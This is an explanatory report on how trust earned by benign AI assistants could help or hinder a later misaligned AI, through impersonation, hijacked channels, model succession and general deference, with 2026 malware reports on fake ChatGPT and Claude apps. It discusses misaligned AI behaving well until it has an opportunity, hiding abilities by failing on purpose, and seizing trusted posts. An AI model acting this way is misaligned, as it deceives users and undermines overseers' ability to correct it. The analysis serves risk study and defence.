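# Whether trust in benign AI helps a later misaligned AI: impersonation, hijacked channels and inherited trust

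## What people trust when they trust an AI system

Trust in an AI system is a person's willingness to be vulnerable to its actions because they expect it to act well. People show this trust when they let an assistant answer their email, pay their bills or advise them about a symptom. Established trust is trust gained through a record of good service, rather than through advertising, a friendly manner or the user's temperament.

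Most of the systems this report discusses are AI assistants. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) defines an advanced assistant as an artificial agent that people address in ordinary language and that plans and carries out sequences of actions for a user, in line with the user's expectations. A benign AI in fact acts in its users' interests and within its authority. A misaligned AI pursues aims its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Misalignment does not require malice. Gabriel and colleagues give the example of a medical assistant tuned on a Reddit forum where laypeople discuss their illnesses. Its advice would sound compelling, but doctors would not endorse it.

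Suppose benign assistants serve people well for some years, and then a misaligned AI arrives. People's trust in the benign assistants might hinder it, for instance because those assistants already hold the accounts and permissions it would need. The same trust might also help it, if people treat it as they treated the earlier assistants. Much depends on what exactly people trust, and on whether that can pass to a different system.

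### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

The definition of trust that Gabriel and colleagues describe as widely used comes from management research. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) defined trust as a person's willingness "to be vulnerable to the actions of another party" because they expect that party to do something that matters to them, whether or not they can monitor or control that party. The paper was about colleagues, managers and subordinates, and it warned that its propositions might not hold for relationships outside organisations. Researchers have still applied the definition more widely. In *TRUSTMI*, Lasnier, Froger and colleagues (2026) used it to study how far language-model assistants trust their users, rather than the reverse.

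Willingness is an attitude, and it carries no risk until someone acts on it. Mayer and colleagues propose that a person compares her trust in the other party with the risk she perceives in the situation, and acts only if the trust is greater. So someone may let an assistant draft a letter but refuse to let it move her savings, even though she trusts it equally in both cases. Mayer and colleagues therefore remark that the question "Do you trust them?" is incomplete until one adds what the other party is to do.

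Trustworthiness, as distinct from trust, consists of the qualities that would justify trust, whether or not anyone trusts. Mayer and colleagues name three. Ability is skill within a particular domain. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit in it. Integrity is adherence to principles that person finds acceptable. Each can be high while the others are low. A well-meaning mentor who does not know how the company works can ruin a protégé's career, and a brilliant mentor with no attachment to his protégé may reveal what she told him in confidence if the company would benefit. But people act on their perception of these qualities, so they may trust a system that does not deserve it or refuse to trust one that does.

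Two other parts of the model are relevant to AI. Before people know anything about a particular party, they rely on a general propensity to trust, which varies from person to person. Once they take a risk on that party, a good outcome raises their estimate of its ability, benevolence or integrity, and a bad outcome lowers it. Trust becomes established when the outcomes stay good.

Reliance is weaker than trust. Relying on something means expecting it to keep behaving as it has, without any view about its motives. Mayer and colleagues distinguish trust from predictability with the example of a boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news. His staff can predict what he will do, and for that reason they will not make themselves vulnerable to him. They also say that a farmer who plants a crop is not trusting the weather, because he is not making himself vulnerable to another party.

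Some philosophers hold that people can only rely on an AI system, not trust it, because trust depends on goodwill or commitment and a machine has neither. *Keep Trusting*, a defence of the notion of trustworthy AI, quotes Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who sat on the European Commission's expert group on AI ethics, as calling the notion "conceptual nonsense". Gabriel and colleagues use the word "trust" more broadly, for two reasons. Users often experience the relationship as one of trust even when they know they are dealing with a machine. They can also trust an AI in a derived sense, by trusting the people who built and tested it. *Caveat usor* (2023) takes a middle position. It accepts that some forms of trust need a trustee with motives, but holds that trust can also be an unquestioning attitude, in which a person no longer asks whether a thing is doing its job properly.

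This last sense matters a good deal to the question of a later misaligned AI, but it doesn't fit the 1995 definition well. Mayer and colleagues, following the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, reserve "trust" for cases where a person recognises a risk and accepts it. Someone who no longer considers the alternatives has what Luhmann calls confidence. A long-standing user of an assistant may well have moved from trust to confidence. She is exposed in both states, but a user who still weighs the risk has some chance of noticing that the situation has changed. This section doesn't need to settle the philosophical dispute over whether a machine can really betray anyone, since the user's exposure is the same either way.

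### Competence and aims

Gabriel and colleagues distinguish two types of trust in AI assistants. Competence trust is the belief that the assistant has the skills to do what it is supposed to do. Alignment trust is the belief that the assistant, or its developer, has the right motives and commitments towards the user, so that the assistant's aims match the user's interests and values. *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (2024), a conference paper by several of the same researchers, builds on this distinction to examine when such trust is justified.

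A record of good service supports trust in an assistant's competence better than trust in its aims. Forty correctly paid bills show that an assistant can pay bills, but we would expect the same record from one that serves its user only while someone checks the results, or until a larger sum is within reach. Mayer and colleagues note that an employee may cooperate with a colleague he does not trust because he expects a manager to punish any betrayal, and that he may stop cooperating once the manager is gone. They add that tight control can keep trust from developing, because observers attribute the good conduct to the control. Users of AI may make the opposite mistake and attribute to the assistant's character what the developer's testing and monitoring produced.

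People can also place trust in the aims of either the assistant or the company behind it. Gabriel and colleagues describe a user who regards her assistant as a friend that books holidays to suit her, when it is designed to favour airlines and hotels that have paid for access. This assistant is not benign, because it does not act in her interests, but it is also not misaligned in the sense defined above, because it does what its developer intended. Her mistake is about the company, and it shows that a user can be wrong about whose aims a system serves even when the system works as designed.

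Users form their views about an assistant's aims partly by analogy and partly by feeling. For example, someone who asks for medical advice may expect the assistant to show the commitment that a doctor's professional duties require. In the research that Gabriel and colleagues review, human-like looks and behaviour raise emotional trust, and socially warm behaviour such as personalised replies can make up for low reliability. Most of those studies took place in controlled settings.

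*How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows why a single score for "trust in AI" can mislead. In its experiment, 270 American Reddit users saw an AI assistant on a mock Reddit page. Some saw it only summarize the post, while others saw it add topic tags and a fact-check as well. Half of each group also saw reasons for the output. Seeing more functions led people to rate the assistant as more versatile. No other main effect was significant after statistical correction, and the reasons did not reliably make the assistant seem more intelligent. Participants who thought the assistant was more intelligent also rated it higher on ability, integrity and benevolence. When perceived intelligence was held constant, those who saw it as more like a person rated it higher on benevolence, but not reliably on ability or integrity.

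These last results are correlations from one short encounter with a harmless assistant, so they are weak evidence about trust built over years. They do suggest that people can believe a system means well just because it seems like a person, and a misaligned AI could seem like a person as easily as a benign one.

### What the user can see

Mayer and colleagues built their definition for a relationship with an *identifiable* party. This condition is harder to meet with an AI assistant than between two people in an office, because the product has layers. The bottom layer is the model, the trained program that generates the answers. A company builds an application around the model, connects the application to tools such as a mailbox or a payment service, and gives it a name. Gabriel and colleagues note that one firm may develop the model while another deploys the assistant, so it can be hard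 to settle even who is responsible for an error.

Users almost never observe the model. They identify the assistant by other things:

- A name, with its logo, voice and manner of writing.
- A channel, meaning the account, app, web address or connection through which a system reaches people and acts for them.
- An office, such as "the company's assistant" or "the clinic's chatbot". An office outlasts its holders, as the post of bank manager does, and people defer to whoever fills it.
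- The general category "AI", about which most people hold some opinion before they try a particular product.

All four can stay the same while the model changes. The user can then check only the quality of the output, which she is often least able to judge when she most needs to. Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025) point out in *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* that people often turn to chatbots for subjects they do not know well. This let the researchers study what happens when someone secretly swaps a sound chatbot for a corrupted one halfway through a session.

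In security engineering, a system's attack surface is all the points where an attacker can try to enter or influence it. The term can refer only to software and devices, but here it also includes the system's users, because an attacker can reach the system through a person who acts on what an assistant says. Trust may widen the attack surface, because a trusting user grants more permissions and checks less. Trust may also narrow it if the user becomes reluctant to deal with anything except the assistant she knows.

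### An assistant of two years' standing

In an invented but ordinary example, a woman has used the same assistant for two years for her email, payments and medical questions.

| | What she has observed | What she infers | What she has permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Drafts that sound like her, correct meeting times, and one reply to the wrong colleague, which she caught | It knows her contacts and keeps her correspondence private | Reading the whole mailbox and sending in her name |
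| Payments | Bills paid on time, in amounts that match her bank statements | It will not spend her money for anyone else's benefit | Paying known payees up to a monthly limit without asking |
| Medical questions | Clear and patient answers, two of which her doctor later confirmed | Its advice is sound and puts her health first | Seeing her prescriptions and test results |

Her observations are good evidence, within limits. She can check the payments completely against her bank statements. On medicine, she has two confirmations and a general impression of clarity. She has no evidence about privacy, because someone could copy her mailbox without changing the original. She infers much more than she has observed, especially about the system's aims.

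Her permissions can outlast the beliefs that led her to grant them. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, granting each one was a single act of risk-taking, which she performed when her trust exceeded the risk she saw. A standing permission then continues the risk without any new decision. If her trust fades, the assistant can still send mail in her name until she revokes the permission. An old permission may also allow more than she had in mind if the assistant gains new abilities. Gabriel and colleagues warn that people who know an older version of an assistant may underestimate what an update has added.

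The table has no column for the model. The company may have replaced the model several times over two years, so the record she relies on may belong to several systems. The name, the app, the account and her habit of asking have stayed the same.

Now vary the case, one change at a time.

- She buys a new phone, searches for the assistant and installs a fake app with the same name and icon. This is *impersonation*: presenting oneself as a trusted system without controlling its genuine channel.
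- Someone steals the account through which the assistant works and sends her messages from inside the real app. This is a *hijacked channel*: a genuine channel controlled or used by someone other than its rightful operator.
- The company retires the model overnight and puts a new one in its place. This is *succession*: the authorised replacement of one model by another under the same name, with the same users and permissions.
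- On a travel site she meets an unfamiliar AI from a company she has never heard of, and she takes its advice because AI has served her well. This is *general deference*: readiness to follow advice because it comes from an AI, whichever AI it is.

The four cases differ in which parts of the user's trust carry over. The fake app has her belief in the assistant but none of her permissions until she enters her password or grants access again. The thief who controls the account has both from the start, but the company or the user can shut him out once they discover the theft. The new model also has both, and there is no theft to discover. The travel site's AI has only her expectation that such systems give good advice, without her permissions or her belief in a particular assistant.

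In each case, the woman with the phone could be dealing with a human criminal, a careless company or a misaligned AI, and the three might look exactly alike to her, so ordinary fraud is a useful source of evidence about AI. The comparison is more reliable for what she notices and clicks than for what the attacker does, because a misaligned AI may be more patient than a thief and have different aims and means.

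One case lies outside all four. The assistant that served her for two years may have been misaligned from the beginning, and behaved well because it had no good opportunity to do otherwise. In that case she trusted the wrong system from the start, rather than transferring her trust from one system to another. Its record of good behavior was accurate but didn't reveal the misalignment.

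## Whether a benign AI can use up trust before a misaligned one arrives

Benign assistants that arrive first might protect people from a later misaligned AI, even if nobody planned it, by occupying or using up resources that the later AI could otherwise exploit. This is called *pre-emption*. The idea makes good sense for some kinds of money and computing power, but much less sense for trust, because a person who trusts one assistant can also trust another.

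### The pre-emption argument

The argument has three premises:

1. Weaker AI systems come before the dangerous one, and at least some of them are benign.
2. These earlier systems find and use many of the opportunities that a misaligned AI would need, such as paid work, underpriced shares and poorly secured computers.
3. Once someone has used an opportunity, it is gone.

If all three hold, the later misaligned AI finds less to exploit and gains power more slowly.

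The alignment researcher Paul Christiano stated the idea clearly in a dispute about how AI might take over. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who is very pessimistic about controlling advanced AI, had written about "pivotal acts". These are single decisive steps, such as restricting access to powerful computers, by which the owners of an aligned AI would stop anyone else from building a misaligned one. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano replied that no single act has to be decisive. In his view, aligned systems can shorten the dangerous period by advancing alignment research, demonstrating the danger convincingly, and consuming the "free energy", or unexploited advantages, that an unaligned AI might have used to grow explosively.

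Christiano says his list of disagreements is mostly stated without argument, and he gives free energy only part of a sentence, so the premises above are a reconstruction of what his remark requires. He doesn't mention trust. Applying the argument to trust requires a fourth premise, the weakest of the four, that trust is one of the things earlier systems use up.

### Whether benign systems come first

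Christiano supports the first premise by arguing that developers constantly train AI systems to do things that look impressive, which selects against any system that hides its abilities. He concludes that before anyone has an AI that can develop molecular nanotechnology, they will have had systems that did something slightly less impressive. Vanessa Kosoy, in *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* (2023), objects that this depends on the design of the system. If developers train an AI in a field with plenty of data and then apply it in a field with little, it could hide its ability in the second field by failing on purpose.

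Kosoy traces several of the disagreements between Christiano and Yudkowsky to "takeoff", the pace at which AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful. Christiano expects a slow takeoff, in which each small advance spreads through the economy before the next one builds on it. Yudkowsky expects sudden jumps, and important advances that have little economic effect before one developer pulls far ahead. Pre-emption requires something like a slow takeoff, because the benign systems must have time to act and must be nearly as capable as the misaligned AI to find the opportunities it would find.

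Even smooth progress might leave them little time. Christiano has modelled AI progress with the equation dx/dt = x², in which capability x grows faster as it increases. The solution is a hyperbola, which rises smoothly but reaches infinity at a finite date. Kosoy suggests drawing two hyperbolas and following whichever is higher. One represents AI that speeds up research in ordinary ways, such as by providing better tools, and the other represents AI designed specifically to improve itself. When the second curve overtakes the first, growth may speed up sharply without a jump in capability, which would bring the explosive phase much closer than it had seemed. Kosoy takes this theoretical possibility seriously but has no data to support it. In the discussion under the review, one commenter expects steady progress until AI can do research by itself, then a leap to superintelligence within months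 if people allow it.

A long calm period with a sudden end would especially weaken the argument about trust. Weak systems can earn trust by sorting email and paying bills, but only strong systems can find and close the subtle opportunities that a far more capable AI would exploit. People could therefore reach the end of the calm period trusting AI a great deal, with most of the "free energy" still unused.

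The first premise also requires some early systems to be benign, and a system isn't benign just because it arrives early. Christiano himself says that by the time AI could defeat humans with nanotechnology, earlier systems will either have killed people "in more boring ways" or have radically advanced human research and development. He agrees with Yudkowsky that, above some level of capability, an AI with almost any motive might perform well in training because doing so preserves its influence.

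Cautious developers also can't simply make sure they go first. Karnofsky (2022), in *Racing through a minefield*, describes how they may cause a catastrophe if they move too fast, while someone less cautious may cause one if they move too slowly. Pre-emption gives them a reason to hurry, but hurrying makes it more likely that the system they release is misaligned, in which case there is no benign AI to do the pre-empting.

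### Whether a used opportunity is gone

Economists call a resource rival if one party's use of it leaves less for others, as with a sandwich, and non-rival if it does not, as with a recipe. The third premise of the pre-emption argument is true of rival resources that people consume but false of non-rival ones. Things that people hold without consuming, such as a house or a job, fall in between, because they are unavailable to others only while the holder keeps them.

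| Resource | What happens when a benign AI uses it first | What a later misaligned AI finds |
|---|---|---|
| An underpriced share | Its purchases push the price up | The easy profit has gone |
| An hour of computing time | The hour passes | Later hours, available to whoever controls the machine |
| A security flaw in a program | The flaw remains unless someone repairs it | An entry point, or a repaired program |
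| The post of default assistant on a phone | The post gains users, habits and permissions | An occupied post that it may be able to take over |
| A person's trust | It usually grows if the service is good | A person who can still trust another system |

The underpriced share is the best case for pre-emption. Once well-informed traders have bought it up to a fair price, a newcomer cannot make the same profit, however clever it is. The security flaw is different because exploiting it does not close it, just as a burglar who climbs through an unlocked window leaves it unlocked for the next one. A benign AI prevents later misuse of the flaw only if it fixes it.

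A benign AI also acts within its authority, which limits the security weaknesses it can fix. It may repair its own user's computer, but it may not break into a stranger's computer to repair it. A misaligned AI would therefore still find whatever the owners had neglected to protect. Gaps also remain where the two systems want different things. Years of defence against thieves would leave bank accounts well protected, but a misaligned AI might want something no thief had wanted, such as control over how a company trains its next model.

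Partial pre-emption protects people more when a misaligned AI needs a large amount of something than when it needs a single success. If benign systems already do 95 per cent of the paid work that AI can do, a misaligned AI that needs wages to buy computers can compete for only the remaining 5 per cent. If benign systems have repaired 95 of 100 insecure servers, a misaligned AI that needs one server to operate from can still choose among the other five. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* calls this the "many-to-one" problem, in which defenders must secure many weak points because an attacker needs only one. The essay attributes many historical victories of offence over defence to this asymmetry, but it also says that aligned AI might shift the balance towards defence in some areas.

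### Why trust is not used up

Trusting one AI assistant does not leave a person with less trust for the next, just as trusting one doctor does not leave a patient with less trust for another. In the model of Mayer and colleagues, good outcomes strengthen trust, so acting on trust tends to increase it.

If anything could use up people's trust in AI, it would be bad service, which a benign AI is the least likely to provide. An early AI that cheated its users in small ways might make them much warier of a later one that meant to cheat them in large ways. That would be a kind of pre-emption, but the early AI would itself be harmful, and people would suffer real losses.

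Several things close to trust can be used up, however, which probably explains part of the argument's appeal. A user's attention is limited. If she has asked her usual assistant about a rash and followed its advice, she has no reason to ask an unfamiliar AI the same question. Her money is also limited, and money that a benign assistant has put into her pension is not in her current account, where a swindler might ask for it. But her limited attention protects her only while the assistant keeps earning it, so that protection lapses when the assistant is offline or refuses to answer a question.

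She may also become warier of unfamiliar AIs. Once she has had an assistant that knows her affairs for two years, an unknown AI that asks for access to her mailbox has to explain why she needs another assistant. Her wariness is useful to her, and it would slow a misaligned AI that arrived under its own name. But she is wary because she has learned to tell one assistant from another, not because she is short of trust, and the benefit lasts only as long as she can tell them apart. A benign AI might also teach people to recognise manipulation, but that benefit too would come from what they learn rather than from trust running out.

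### Positions that only one system can hold

Defenders of pre-emption can reasonably reply that a misaligned AI needs people's trust only for what it leads them to hand over. Some of that can have only one holder at a time, so a benign AI that holds it keeps a misaligned AI from having it. A phone may have one default assistant that answers when the user presses the button. A company may give a single system the authority to approve payments, or administrator rights over its network, which allow the holder to install software, read files and create accounts.

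A benign AI that holds such a position can also actively defend it. An AI administrator, for example, can refuse to install a suspicious program, or notice an odd login and shut the intruder out. This is closer to what writers on deploying aligned AI have in mind. In *Nearcast-based deployment problem analysis*, Karnofsky (2022) imagines a leading AI company that has built aligned and very powerful systems, and recommends that it deploy them for "defense/deterrence/hardening", in partnership with governments and through commercial and nonprofit channels. Kosoy prefers the term "AI defense system" to "pivotal act" because the first term leaves open what form the defence would take. On both accounts, the benign systems have to be good at defending something, and popularity alone would not be enough.

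These positions are also less exclusive than they look. A computer network is limited to one administrator only by its owner's choice, and the owner can grant the same rights to a second system at any time if that seems likely to save money. A phone has one default assistant, but its owner may use a different assistant on her laptop and another at work. A benign AI that holds one of these positions therefore blocks a misaligned AI only if the owner also refuses to create more of them.

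The harder problem for the reply is that a hijacker or a new model can take over the benign AI's position. A hijacker who gains control of the administrator account can do everything the benign AI could do with it. A new model that replaces the old one gets the same access, with the company's approval. In both cases the position is more valuable because of the benign AI's years of service, during which people connected more accounts to it, raised its spending limits and stopped reading its reports.

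If a company has never used an AI administrator, a misaligned AI that wants to control its network must persuade the managers to create such a post, choose it for the job, and give it broad rights before it has shown what it can do. Somebody could refuse at each step. In a second company, where a benign AI has done the job for three years, the managers made those decisions long ago, and the misaligned AI only needs to get into the existing post. The second company may well be safer than the first if access to the post is well secured and the benign AI is alert, but it is probably less safe if its main protection is that everyone is happy with the benign AI.

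Computing power has the same weakness as trust, because a data centre run by a benign AI is unavailable to a misaligned one only until the misaligned one seizes it. The weakness affects everything that a benign AI holds rather than consumes. Only consumed opportunities, such as the profit on the underpriced share, are permanently unavailable to a misaligned AI.

### A simple model of who benefits

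A benign AI that comes first has two opposite effects on a later misaligned one. It may make people warier of unfamiliar AI, which hinders the newcomer. It also creates a trusted identity, which helps the newcomer if people mistake it for the system they know. A simple model, with all its numbers invented, can illustrate how the two effects compare.

The acceptance rate of a system is the share of its requests or recommendations that people act on. The model has four quantities:

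- a0 is the acceptance rate that a misaligned AI would have if no benign AI had come first.
- aT is the acceptance rate of the trusted system.
- aU is the acceptance rate of an unknown AI once a benign one is established.
- q is the chance that a person takes the misaligned AI for the trusted one.

When a person takes the misaligned AI for the trusted one, she accepts its requests at the rate aT. Otherwise she treats it as an unknown AI and accepts at the rate aU. Its average acceptance rate is therefore q·aT + (1 − q)·aU, and established trust helps the attacker when

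q·aT + (1 − q)·aU > a0.

If aT is greater than aU, we can solve for q and get a threshold:

q > (a0 − aU) / (aT − aU).

Suppose people would accept 10% of a misaligned AI's requests if no benign AI had come before it (a0 = 0.10). They accept 40% of requests from a benign assistant they trust (aT = 0.40), but its presence halves the share they accept from unfamiliar AIs, to 5% (aU = 0.05). The threshold is then 0.05 / 0.35, or about 14%. If people mistake the misaligned AI for the trusted assistant more often than that, it does better than it would have done without the benign AI.

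| Chance of mistaken identity (q) | Requests accepted out of 1,000 | Compared with 100 if no benign AI had come first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | Half as many |
| 0.10 | 85 | Slightly fewer |
| 0.14 | About 100 | About the same |
| 0.30 | 155 | Half as many again |
| 1 | 400 | Four times as many |

The threshold is low because the trusted system's acceptance rate is far above the other rates. Compared with the baseline of 0.10, each case of mistaken identity raises the attacker's chance of acceptance by 0.30, while each correct identification lowers it by only 0.05. Even if people rejected every request from an unknown AI (aU = 0), the threshold would rise only to 0.10 / 0.40, or one in four. More trust in the genuine assistant lowers the threshold, to about one in fifteen if aT is 0.80. The benign AI is most protective where people would otherwise have been very credulous. If a0 were 0.20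 instead of 0.10, the threshold would be about 0.43.

Impersonation and channel hijacking both raise q. A fake app or a copied voice is meant to pass for the genuine assistant, and messages from a hijacked account give people little reason for suspicion because the account is real. Together, the two methods can raise q above the threshold even when neither would do so alone. Suppose that a misaligned AI sends a tenth of its requests through hijacked accounts, where everyone takes it for the trusted system, and that a tenth of its other requests pass as genuine because of a convincing imitation. Then q is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.10, or 0.19, and the acceptance rate is about 0.12. With only one of these methods, q would be 0.10, which is below the threshold.

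Succession sets q to 1, because people apply all their established trust to the new model. They know which product they are using, and their only mistake is to assume that it has the same aims as before. In the example, the acceptance rate goes straight to 0.40.

General deference raises aU even when people don't mistake one AI for another. If good experience with one assistant leads people to follow any AI, aU might rise to 0.15. That is more than a0, so the misaligned AI benefits even at q = 0, when nobody mistakes it for another AI. A smaller increase in aU, to 0.08, lowers the threshold for q from 0.14 to about 0.06. Whether aU rises or falls is an empirical question, since a good assistant could make people more or less willing to listen to other AIs.

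### What the model omits

The formula counts every acceptance equally, whatever is at stake. People give a trusted assistant larger tasks, so each request it makes may be worth more to an attacker. If a request accepted from the trusted system is worth five times as much as one accepted from a stranger, the threshold for q falls from 0.14 to less than 0.03. But all the acceptance rates would presumably fall for a request to transfer someone's life savings. The formula also leaves out actions within standing permissions, which a hijacker or successor can take without making a request that the user could refuse.

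Suspicion protects people less when an attacker can try many times. At an acceptance rate of 0.10, the chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts is 1 − 0.90²⁰, or about 88 per cent. If greater wariness lowers the rate to 0.05, the chance is still about 64 per cent. After 50 attempts the chances are over 99 and 92 per cent, so an attacker that needs only one success loses little from the added wariness. Treating the attempts as independent is reasonable if the attacker approaches 50 different people, but less so if it asks the same person 50 times.

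Discovery can offset the advantage of a trusted channel. Suppose a hijacked assistant makes 100 requests before its owner notices and closes the account. At an acceptance rate of 0.40, it gets 40 acceptances. An unknown AI with a rate of 0.10 that makes 1,000 requests unnoticed gets 100. So an attacker with access to a trusted channel might do worse than one without it, if people watch trusted channels closely and can shut them quickly. But the attacker might save the channel for a single valuable request, and then even a quick response would come too late.

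The least certain number in the model is a0, the misaligned AI's acceptance rate in a history where no benign AI came first. Nobody can observe it where people already use AI assistants. In the example, the misaligned AI is a stranger that makes requests from the day it arrives. It could instead serve people well for years and earn their trust itself, which might be fairly easy with no established rival. a0 would then rise from 0.10 towards 0.40. If it reached 0.40, an earlier benign AI would leave the misaligned AI worse off for any q below 1, and no better off at q = 1. This is the strongest argument that benign AI protects people by arriving early. It leaves their capacity to trust intact, but it takes the opportunity to become the trusted assistant.

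## Impersonation of a trusted AI by another system

An impersonator benefits from a track record that another system earned. In the invented example of the woman with a new phone, the fake app has never paid a bill for her, but it has the name and icon of the assistant that has. Whether the app fools her depends on how she recognises her assistant and how hard those identifying marks are for someone else to copy.

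### Signs and what they cost

Nobody can see trustworthiness, so people infer it from things they can see. The economist Michael Bacharach and the sociologist Diego Gambetta built a theory on this in two 2001 chapters, *Trust in Signs* and *Trust as Type Detection*. They call the hidden qualities *krypta* and the visible signs *manifesta*. A taxi passenger cannot see whether the driver is honest, but she can see the licence on his dashboard. The question of whether to trust him then becomes whether to trust the licence. A *mimic*, such as a robber with a forged licence, displays the sign without having the quality.

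A sign protects people only if it costs a mimic more than it costs an honest party, and more than the mimic stands to gain. If c is the cost of displaying the sign and g is the gain that trust brings, the sign separates the two completely when

c(honest) < g(honest) and c(mimic) > g(mimic).

The idea comes from economics and biology. Michael Spence argued that employers can infer something about ability from a degree if able people find it easier to earn. Amotz Zahavi argued that a mate can infer something about an animal's strength from a burdensome ornament, because a weak animal could not carry it. A bank's marble hall works in the same way, because a real bank recovers the expense over decades and a swindler who plans to disappear next month does not. If a few swindlers can afford marble, the hall is still evidence of a real bank, though weaker.

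A user who trusts an AI because she recognises it makes two inferences. She infers from the app's icon that it is her assistant, and from her assistant's record that it is trustworthy. Bacharach and Gambetta call the marks that support the first inference a signature. Good service strengthens only the second inference, so it makes a copy of the icon more useful to an impersonator without making the icon harder to copy.

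Suppose, with invented figures, that a convincing fake app costs $2,000 to build and distribute. While the assistant is new and people trust it with very little, the fake would earn its maker only $500, so he doesn't build it. Two years later, people connect their bank accounts to the assistant without hesitation, and the same fake would earn him $20,000. The icon still costs the same to copy, but that cost no longer deters him. A benign AI that earns trust by serving people well can therefore weaken the protection its own signature gives.

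### The marks of an AI assistant

Anyone can copy a name or a logo in seconds. Trademark law deters only mimics whom the owner can find and sue, so it works better against rival companies than against anonymous criminals. Whole websites are nearly as easy to copy. Cohen (2026), in *AI Coding Tools Under Fire*, describes a "pixel-perfect" replica of a page belonging to Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude. TechRadar's *Infostealers are being disguised as Claude Code* reports fake download pages that looked almost identical to those of Anthropic and of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

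A person's manner can be an informative signal because it is hard to fake. *Smiling is a Costly Signal of Cooperation Opportunities* (2011) reports an experiment with a trust game, in which one player decides whether to send money to another, who may or may not return a fair share. The potential recipients first recorded video clips. Viewers rated the smiles of those playing for higher stakes as more convincing, and were more willing to send money to people who smiled convincingly. Most people find it hard to smile convincingly on demand, but an operator can give a language model a warm tone with one line of instructions, whatever the system's aims are.

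An assistant's knowledge of its user is harder to copy. After two years, the real assistant can mention the woman's sister or last month's prescription, which a fake with no history with her could not do. Testing for this knowledge would help her spot a fake, but gaps might not make her suspicious because people expect a fresh installation to have forgotten things. An impostor that has read her email would also have much of the same information as the real assistant.

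The exact web address is the best of the ordinary marks of identity because only one party can hold it at a time. A mimic would have to steal the real address to use it, which would be channel hijacking. But lookalike addresses cost a few dollars and fool anyone who does not read closely. TechRadar's *Threat actors are clearly adapting to the widespread interest* describes a malicious site whose address joined the word "pro" to the name Claude. Many people never compare addresses. According to Check Point Research's *Impersonation, Click Hijacking and TDS*, people looking for popular software usually click the first search result and trust a page that looks professional and links to the real project.

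Other people's approval can also be bought. Check Point Research's *From Stars to Upvotes* (2026) describes a criminal who had no famous name to use, so he built a false reputation for a malicious program with fake accounts, flattering comments on YouTube and articles on legitimate news sites.

### Why checking may not deter mimics

Users can check for impersonation, and mimics should take that into account. *Strategic dynamics of social mimicry* (2013) treats mimicry and detection as a game, because the amount of mimicry and the effort people put into detecting it depend on each other. In that model, the amount of mimicry depends on how much the targets care about catching mimics, not on what the mimics want. If detection is moderately accurate, mimicry may stay rare even when the stakes are extreme.

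A stripped-down version with invented numbers shows the reasoning. Let m be the share of apps under a trusted name that are fake, L the loss from installing a fake, k the cost of checking an app, and a the chance that a check exposes a fake. Checking is worthwhile for a user when m·a·L is greater than k. If fakes become more common than that, users check more and mimicry stops paying. If fakes become rarer, users stop checking and mimics return. The share of fakes therefore settles around

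m = k / (a·L).

If a check costs $1 of the user's time and works 80 per cent of the time, and a fake costs its victim $500, then about one app in 400 is fake. If the check instead requires $20 worth of expert help, the share rises to one in 20. Under this formula, the share of fakes does not depend on how much the mimic gains.

But the balance forms only if a mimic loses something when a check exposes the fake. Let p be the share of users who check, a the chance that a check catches a fake, G the mimic's gain from a success, F the loss from exposure and c the cost of an attempt. The mimic's expected payoff is then (1 − p·a)·G − p·a·F − c. If F and c are close to zero, this is positive even when every user checks, because one fake in five still gets through. Someone who can open a new account under a new name within minutes has little to lose from exposure and spends little on each attempt,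 so the reassuring result probably doesn't apply to most impersonation of AI brands.

### What security companies found in 2026

The best-documented sample comes from *Fake AI, real malware*, which reviews a year of cases, from July 2025 to June 2026, from a service in which analysts at the security company Sophos monitor customers' computers. The analysts had tagged 86 cases as involving AI. In 25 of them, legitimate programming tools had set off an alarm, and another 27 contained an AI-related word only by coincidence. Sophos added four cases from other investigations to the remaining 34. Of these 38 cases, 30 were impersonations of AI software, and attackers used Claude as the lure in 26. Typically, someone searched for an AI coding tool, followed a malicious advertisement or a manipulated search result to a lookalike site, and carried out the installation steps there.

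Kaspersky (2026), another security company, reported a far larger number, more than 92,000 attacks disguised as AI services that its products detected between January and early May 2026. Of these, 49 per cent imitated ChatGPT and 18 per cent each imitated Claude and Google's Gemini. Kaspersky's separate release, *Malware attacks on SMBs disguised as AI services surged by five times* (2026), covers small and medium-sized businesses.

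| Source | What it counts | Period | Brands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophos | 38 confirmed incidents, 30 of them software impersonation | July 2025 to June 2026 | Claude in 26 |
| Kaspersky, worldwide | Over 92,000 detections | January to early May 2026 | ChatGPT 49% |
| Kaspersky, smaller businesses | Over 33,300 detections | January to April 2026 | ChatGPT 42% |
| Cohen | At least 20 campaigns | February 2025 to March 2026 | From ChatGPT to little-known video tools |

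These numbers measure different things. A detection means that a Kaspersky product recognised a suspicious file, and one campaign can produce thousands of them. Kaspersky also includes "potentially unwanted applications", which cover nuisances as well as serious malware. Sophos counted cases that analysts had examined individually, but only among its own customers. The leading brand may differ because of who those customers are, since people in companies often look for coding tools and private users often look for a chatbot. Nobody counted the people who saw a fake and left it alone, so the figures can't be used to estimate q, the chance in the earlier model that someone takes an impostor for the trusted system.

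Sophos also describes a browser extension that posed as Perplexity, an AI search service, and diverted users' searches. Four Sophos customers had installed it from Google's extension store, where it had a 4.7-star rating from 67 reviews and was listed as having 10,000 users. This was impersonation because the extension had never belonged to Perplexity, even though the store was genuine. A fake model hosted on the real ChatGPT site would be different, because the attacker would be using the assistant's own channel.

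A company can put a digital signature on a program, which is very hard to forge without the company's secret key. In the Yoba campaign, which the security company Check Point disclosed in October 2026, the attackers used genuine signed programs instead of forging signatures. They set up projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for supposed desktop apps called GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus. Help Net Security's *Yoba malware hides in fake desktop versions of ChatGPT and Claude* (2026) explains that each download contained a genuine program signed by OpenAI or Anthropic, together with a malicious file that the program loaded when the victim ran it. Check Point found no indication that anyone had broken into either company.

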